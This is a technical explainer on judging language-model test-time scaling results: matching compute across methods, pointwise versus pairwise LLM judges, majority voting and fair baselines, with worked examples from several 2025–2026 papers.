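A judge can also produce a fine-grained score in a single call. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, as Liu and colleagues did during training. It also repeats the evaluation and splits it into separate criteria. It reports 86.5% on Terminal-Bench V2 and 78.2% on SWE-bench Verified without extra training, though these results also depend on the model that wrote the candidates.

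The weighted average is the value that repeated sampling of the score would approach. It removes ties and some of the variance but not the bias, so the wrong HMMT candidate with an average rating of 9.95 would still get about 9.95. Kwok and colleagues combine their finer scores with comparisons in the Probabilistic Pivot Tournament. Buvanesh and colleagues cite Kwok and colleagues as also finding that a judge ranks candidates better when given them together.

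On the matched pairs that GPT-5 judged, agreement with the reference would rise from 60.5% to 75.2% if finer scores resolved every tie as accurately as the existing scores ranked the untied pairs. This is a rough ceiling on what finer scores could achieve, and it would close almost three quarters of the gap to the pairwise judge's 80.6%. The small gain from averaging five scores suggests that the real share is lower, at least for that judge. The repeated pointwise ratings in Buvanesh and colleagues' experiments are also fine-grained, because each is an average of many, but they still had more bias than ratings from groups.

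## Reading test-time scaling results when compute is matched

Most selection methods become more accurate as they use more compute, so a reader can't judge a difference between two of them without knowing how much each one used. Knowing that a comparison is "compute-matched" isn't enough, because researchers match different quantities and the choice can change which method does better.

### What can be matched

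| Measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Model calls | The length of each call |
| Tokens written | The solutions a judge has to read |
| Tokens read and written | Reading a token usually costs less than writing one |
| Money | Prices differ between providers and change over time |
| Elapsed time | The total work of machines running side by side |
| Training rollouts | The length of each rollout, and the compute of any separate judge |

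These measures can differ widely for the same method. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) tests a verifier that rewrites a solution as a series of small steps, has language models check them, and either certifies the answer or declines to give one. The verifier writes an average of 44,761 tokens per problem and reads 71,628, while a single attempt at solving the problem writes 5,284 and reads 795. The verifier is therefore equivalent to about 8 attempts if only written tokens count, and about 19 if all tokens count equally. At the prices that Buvanesh and colleagues use for GPT-OSS-20B, $0.03 per million tokens read and $0.10 per million written, it costs about as much as 12 attempts. A majority vote over 12 attempts would therefore exceed the verifier's budget if only written tokens count, fall below it if all tokens count equally, and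 match it at these prices.

Methods that use the same number of passes and score about the same can still differ in elapsed time. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gave several methods eight passes each on 2,000 factual questions. Making four attempts, each with a round of self-checking, scored 30.4% and took 59 minutes. The paper's own method, which picks from eight attempts made in parallel, scored 30.1% in 36 minutes. The self-checking method got six more questions right but took over 60% longer. Revising a single answer eight times in a row took 101 minutes and scored only 26.0%.

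Some comparisons match only part of the compute. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026), every method generates the same number of solutions, and the paper treats verifier calls as the main use of compute. One version of its method reached 51.8% accuracy with 54 verifier calls, while checking everything reached 45.0% with 64. That result is sound when compute is measured in verifier calls. But majority voting makes no verifier calls, so it uses less total compute than the other methods for the same number of solutions.

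Other comparisons have no shared measure of compute. Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, train a copy of the model on invented practice problems before it attempts each target problem. They also scale up the rival methods, but measure each in its own unit, such as attempts or rounds of prompt revision. Without a verifier, their method raised average accuracy by 35 points on a set of hard programming problems. The experiment doesn't show how well the rival methods would have done with the compute spent on training.

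### The V1 training comparison

V1-PairRL and V1-PointRL trained on the same number of rollouts, but Singh and colleagues gave them different budgets at test time. V1-PairRL scored 53.9% on LiveCodeBench-v5 using twice as many comparisons as there were programs.

| Per problem, at test time | V1-PairRL | V1-PointRL |
|---|---|---|
| Programs written | 16 | 16 |
| Judge calls | 32 | 16 |
| All calls | 48 | 32 |
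| Programs read by the judge, counting repeats | 64 | 16 |
| Average ratings per program | 4 | 1 |

PairRL's 6.5-point lead on that benchmark therefore came with 1.5 times as many calls and four times as much reading by the judge. The comparison lacks a baseline with repeated pointwise scoring. PointRL could have scored every program twice with the same number of judge calls as PairRL, or four times with the same number of ratings. It could also have written 24 programs and scored each one once, for 48 calls in total.

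Repeated scoring would probably close part of the gap. In the two averaging studies described in the previous section, using four or five ratings per answer raised accuracy by about 3 points over a single rating. Those studies used different judges and tasks, so the figure is only a rough guide. Averaging would also break some ties, which may be common because PointRL's training rewards ratings near the ends of the scale.

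None of this affects PairRL's higher pass@1, which involves no judging at test time. The comparison with ordinary RL also holds, since both models used V1-Infer with 32 calls and PairRL scored higher. But the published results don't show that training on pairs leads to better selection than pointwise training at equal compute. Testing that would also require running PointRL with V1-Infer, to separate the effect of the training format from that of the selection format.

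Training compute may also have differed between the two arms. PairRL used four of its eight rollouts per problem for verdicts, while ordinary RL used all eight for programs, so which arm used more compute depends on whether programs or verdicts are longer. Singh and colleagues don't report the tokens or hours each arm used. Judging probably didn't take up most of the compute, because four verdicts per problem is a small number compared with the full set of comparisons that made training take six times as long in an earlier experiment.

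A developer pays for training once but pays for selection on every question. If training with comparisons costs an extra $10,000 and saves one cent of judging per question, it pays for itself after a million questions. A method can therefore be worth its cost in a popular product even if it isn't on a research benchmark.

### V1-Infer with 64 calls

Singh and colleagues matched the number of calls when they tested V1-Infer on models without the extra training. Each method had 64 calls per problem. Pointwise selection used 32 to write programs and 32 to score each program once, while pairwise selection used 16 to write programs and 48 to compare them in pairs. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, pointwise selection averaged about 33% on the programming benchmarks and pairwise selection 45%.

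Equal calls don't guarantee equal tokens. If a verdict is λ times as long as a solution, the written tokens, measured in solutions, are

$$\text{pointwise: } 32 + 32\lambda \qquad\qquad \text{pairwise: } 16 + 48\lambda$$

The two arms write the same amount when λ = 1. With verdicts half as long as solutions, the pairwise arm writes less (40 against 48), and with verdicts twice as long it writes more (112 against 96). A verdict on two programs may also be longer than a verdict on one, which would increase the pairwise arm's total. The pairwise judge also reads 96 programs, three times as many as the pointwise judge. The pairwise arm could therefore use either less or more compute than the pointwise arm, though a moderate difference in compute probably would not explain a 12-point lead.

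That 12-point average lead is oddly large. With 16 programs in both arms, the same model gained 6.7 points from pairwise selection on CodeContests and 4.3 on LiveCodeBench-v5. If those gains held, the lead on LiveCodeBench-v6 would have to be about 25 points for the three benchmarks to average 12. More likely, pointwise accuracy fell when the pool doubled, since a larger pool contains more wrong programs for the judge to overrate. In that case, doubling the pool was a poor use of the pointwise arm's extra calls. The test didn't include the option of scoring 16 programs three times each, which would also have taken 64 calls.

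On LiveCodeBench-v6, GPT-OSS-20B reached 76% using V1-Infer with 16 programs and 48 comparisons. It scored lower throughout ten rounds of recursive self-aggregation, in which the model repeatedly combines its candidates into new ones. Those ten rounds take 160 calls, and the model writes a complete solution in each, so V1-Infer probably uses fewer tokens as well as fewer calls.

### Results at equal dollar cost

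Buvanesh and colleagues supply the repeated pointwise baseline and measure everything in dollars. For a pool of N candidates, judged in groups of K over M rounds, the cost per problem is

$$\text{cost} = \frac{1}{10^6}\Big[N\,(p_{\text{in}}\,g_{\text{in}} + p_{\text{out}}\,g_{\text{out}}) + \frac{MN}{K}\,(p_{\text{in}}\,v_{\text{in}} + p_{\text{out}}\,v_{\text{out}})\Big]$$

Here p is the price per million tokens, g is the average number of tokens in a call that writes a solution, and v is the average number in a call to the judge. The subscripts "in" and "out" stand for tokens read and written. For Qwen3.5-4B, which summarises its solutions before judging them, the token counts also include the summaries.

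The SCORPIO paper compares three ways of judging 128 candidates: repeated pointwise scores, V1-Infer, and SCORPIO, which rates random groups of four together. SCORPIO matched or exceeded the best accuracy of the stronger of the other two methods at 17% to 42% lower cost. On the HMMT problems and a set of puzzles, its best accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher. The savings are percentages of the total cost, which includes generating the candidates. If generation made up 40% of the other method's cost and judging the remaining 60%, a total saving of 30% would mean that SCORPIO had halved the cost of judging.

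On LiveCodeBench-v6, however, all three methods reached a similar peak, so a pointwise judge that scores each program repeatedly can apparently match a pairwise tournament there. Singh and colleagues found large gaps on programming problems when the pointwise judge scored each program only once. This suggests that some of the reported advantage of comparisons on code comes from giving the pointwise judge too small a budget, although the experiments differ in pool size, so the result doesn't directly refute theirs.

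The peaks can be similar even though pointwise ratings have more bias, the part of the ranking error that repetition doesn't remove. Accuracy depends only on which candidate comes first, whereas the bias is an average over every pair of a right and a wrong candidate.

SCORPIO also did well against the Probabilistic Pivot Tournament, which combines finer scores with comparisons. Its peak was 8 points higher on HMMT, and on LiveCodeBench-v6 it matched the tournament's accuracy with two thirds of the compute. Both methods used a single evaluation criterion in that test, but the tournament's original design uses several, so the test may understate how well the tournament can perform.

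### Near-equal pairs or random pairs

V1-Infer uses most of its budget to compare candidates with similar scores. Singh and colleagues found that this worked better than comparing random pairs (76.3% vs. 72.5%), but Buvanesh and colleagues conclude that random pairs work better with equal compute. Both groups used GPT-OSS-20B as policy and judge and tested it on LiveCodeBench-v6.

| | Test favouring near-equal pairs | Test favouring random pairs |
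|---|---|---|
| Problems | LiveCodeBench-v6 | LiveCodeBench-v6 and HMMT |
| Candidates per problem | 16 | 128 |
| Budget | 48 comparisons | Equal dollar cost, at several levels |
| What it measured | Accuracy of the final pick | Ranking error over all pairs of a right and a wrong candidate |

The conflict is smaller than it looks. LiveCodeBench-v6 has 131 problems, so the 3.8-point difference is five problems, and the paper reports no spread over repeated runs. Buvanesh and colleagues repeated their scoring twenty times and found that random pairs reduced variance faster on both benchmarks. Random pairs also had lower bias on HMMT, but near-equal pairs had lower bias on LiveCodeBench-v6, which is consistent with the result favouring near-equal pairs on that benchmark. At higher budgets, the total ranking error with random pairs was similar to or lower than with near-equal pairs.

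The evidence for random pairs also concerns the whole ranking. When Buvanesh and colleagues compared the accuracy of the final pick, SCORPIO used groups of four, so its advantage may come partly from the larger groups as well as from the random grouping.

Pool size may explain the rest. With 16 candidates, 48 comparisons cover 40% of the possible pairs and give each candidate six comparisons on average. The scores soon become reliable enough to show which candidates are close in quality. With 128 candidates there are 8,128 possible pairs, and a budget of three times the pool size, as before, covers less than 5% of them. Similar scores may then be a coincidence, and a tournament that relies on them gains little. Neither paper tests this explanation. A test would need to use both kinds of pairing at both pool sizes and measure the accuracy of the final pick.

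Random pairs take less time to judge than a tournament that uses the same compute. A developer can draw all the pairs in advance and run every comparison at once, whereas a tournament runs round by round.

### More candidates or more checking

Majority voting uses the whole compute budget to generate solutions. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a pointwise judge that reasons in writing and scores each solution several times. Earlier papers had compared the two methods at the same number of solutions. By that measure the judge looked efficient, because with 32 verdicts per solution it needed only a quarter as many solutions to match voting.

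The picture changed once the verdicts counted. For S solutions with V verdicts each, the cost in written tokens is

$$C = S\,(1 + \lambda V)$$

where λ is again the length of a verdict relative to a solution. With λ = 2, the value they used for a judge fine-tuned for the task, a solution with 32 verdicts costs as much as 65 solutions without any. A quarter as many solutions then costs about sixteen times as much as voting. Smaller numbers of verdicts made the judge more economical, but it still needed 8 times the compute to match voting on competition mathematics, and 128 times to improve on voting's best result by 3.8%.

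These multiples are dated, because the main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. With QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, the judge needed 4 times the compute to match voting and 16 times to beat it by 2.5%. The judge helped most on hard problems, where the right answer is often not the most common one. Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, so checking is the better use of a large compute budget.

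Singhi and colleagues also estimated how to divide a growing compute budget, C, between solutions and verdicts. The best number of solutions grew as C^0.57, and the best number of verdicts per solution grew as C^0.39. With ten times the compute, one should therefore sample about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many verdicts on each. Their compute formula ignores the tokens a judge reads, so it somewhat underestimates the compute needed for checking.

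Newer evidence from Gupta and colleagues supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. On 100 science questions, they let voting decline to answer when too few attempts agreed, so that both methods answered 35% of the questions. With written tokens matched, the step-checking verifier was right on 87.6% of the questions it answered, and voting over eight attempts was right on 82.9%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to +18.5 points, so either method could be better. With 30 attempts, which take 1.57 times as many total tokens as the verifier, voting answered 41% of the questions and was right on 92.7% of those.

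### The baselines a fair test needs

| Baseline | V1-PairRL against V1-PointRL | V1-Infer with 64 calls | SCORPIO's main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| More candidates for the cheaper method | No | Yes | No, all methods had 128 |
| Majority voting | No | No | No |
| Repeated pointwise scoring | No | No | Yes |
| Ordinary RL with equal training compute | Yes, counted in rollouts | Not applicable | Not applicable |

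A method that uses less compute per candidate should get more candidates, since that is the simplest way to use the spare compute. Buvanesh and colleagues do this in a separate experiment on search, where a method evaluates unfinished solutions and drops the weak ones. They let DeepConf start with twice as many candidates as SCORPIO because it estimates quality from the model's own token probabilities and needs no judge calls. The two had similar peak scores on the 2024 AIME problems. On LiveCodeBench-v6, SCORPIO led the best competing method by 10 points, and extra candidates can't easily explain that lead.

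Majority voting can work for programs too, if it compares their behaviour instead of their text. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (Launer, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) runs every candidate on the same test inputs and chooses the one whose outputs agree most often with the others'. With 64 candidates from Qwen3-4B-Instruct on LiveCodeBench-v6, accuracy rose from 30.8% for a single attempt to 41.2%. A perfect judge would have reached 48.9%, so voting recovered more than half of the possible gain without any judge calls. It also matched or beat GenCluster, which groups programs by behaviour and then spends extra compute on a tournament between the groups.

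Voting had an advantage because it used the benchmark's own test inputs, though not the expected outputs. For a new problem, a model would have to write the inputs, which takes a little extra compute and may miss cases that reveal errors. Voting also depends on correct behaviour being the most common. Yoshiyama and colleagues found that it worked well in that case, dropped sharply when correct behaviour was second most common, and failed when it ranked third or lower. A judge is most valuable when correct behaviour is not the most common, and reporting results for those problems separately shows whether the judge is worth the extra compute.

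Scoring each response several times with a pointwise judge and averaging the scores separates the benefit of comparing responses from the benefit of judging them more than once. This baseline should get the same compute budget as the pairwise judge, on whichever measure of compute the paper states, and the averages should not be rounded, so that they can break ties.

For a fair comparison, the ordinary RL baseline needs the same training compute as the new policy and the same selection method at test time. The number of rollouts is a reasonable first measure of training compute, but tokens or machine hours are better when the runs being compared involve different tasks. If a separate model provides the rewards, the total should include that model's compute.

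Comparing methods at a single compute budget isn't enough, because more compute can make a method worse. When Buvanesh and colleagues enlarged the pool for recursive self-aggregation from 8 to 128 candidates, the method used about sixteen times as much compute, and its final accuracy on LiveCodeBench-v6 fell by 6 points. A comparison at the largest budget alone would have understated the accuracy the method can reach.

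### Two invented policies

The size of a gain from selection can be misleading even when budgets are equal and every baseline is included. The hypothetical policies below each generate sixteen candidates for each of 100 problems. To keep the arithmetic simple, every pool of candidates contains exactly the expected number of right answers.

- Policy A always solves 30 problems, solves 60 others one time in four, and never solves the last 10. Its pass@1 is 45% and its pass@16 is 90%.
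- Policy B always solves 50 problems, solves 20 others half the time, and never solves the last 30. Its pass@1 is 60% and its pass@16 is 70%.

Policy B might result from training Policy A with a reward that makes its common successes more frequent and its rare ones disappear. Suppose a judge picks one candidate from each policy's pool of 16, and is k times as likely to pick any given correct candidate as any given wrong one. On Policy A's uncertain problems, 4 of the 16 candidates are correct, so the chance of a correct pick is 4k/(4k + 12), or k/(k + 3). On Policy B's uncertain problems, 8 are correct, so the chance is 8k/(8k + 8), or k/(k + 1).

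| Judge | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Picks at random (k = 1) | 45% | 60% |
| Weak (k = 3) | 60% | 65% |
| Good (k = 9) | 75% | 68% |
| Faultless | 90% | 70% |

Policy B gains less from selection with every judge. With the good judge, it gains 8 points and Policy A gains 30. Policy A overtakes Policy B once k exceeds about 4.6, and below that Policy B is still the better choice. A paper that reported only gains would nevertheless make Policy A look three times as good with the weak judge (15 points against 5). The reverse mistake is to choose Policy B for its pass@1 and then use sixteen candidates and a good judge, a setting in which Policy A scores higher.

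Policy B also needs less compute to reach 60%. It takes one call, while Policy A needs sixteen candidates and the weak judge. A developer who can run only one attempt per question should choose Policy B, whatever its pass@16.

Something similar happened when Launer and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same programming problems, using agreement with the majority's outputs as the reward. In one run, single-attempt accuracy rose from 30.8% to 36.9%. The share of problems with at least one correct program among 64 fell from 48.9% to 45.0%, and accuracy after voting fell from 41.2% to 40.5%. The gain from voting shrank from 10.4 points to 3.6. The falls are within the margin of error, but all four training runs showed the same pattern. Training had mostly taught the model to produce on its first attempt the answers it could already reach by voting.

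A measure of diversity wouldn't have been a reliable warning for the developer. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) examined groups of different language models that vote on an answer. One common measure is the share of questions that two models don't both get right. Across groups of three models, this measure's rank correlation with the average error rate was between 0.97 and 0.99, so it mostly measured how often the models were wrong. For two attempts by the same policy, it would be 66% for Policy A and 45% for Policy B, and much of that difference arises because Policy A makes more mistakes.

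Kim also shows that a varied pool may help little without a good way to choose from it. In every group of three, at least one weaker model correctly answered some question that the strongest got wrong, but the vote beat the strongest model in only 10%, 5% and 1% of the groups on the three benchmarks. When several models are available, the best single model is another baseline to include.

### Questions to ask of a result

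- How many candidates did each method write, how many judge calls did it make, and how many candidates did each call read?
- Which measure of cost did the researchers match, and would the order change if they counted tokens, money or time?
- Did the pointwise judge get to spend as much as the pairwise one?
- How well does voting do for the same money, on final answers or on the outputs of programs?
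- Did every trained policy use the same selection method, and what did its training cost, including the judge?
- What are pass@1, pass@N and the final accuracy for each policy, not only the gain from selection?
- How many problems does the difference amount to, and does it hold at more than one budget?
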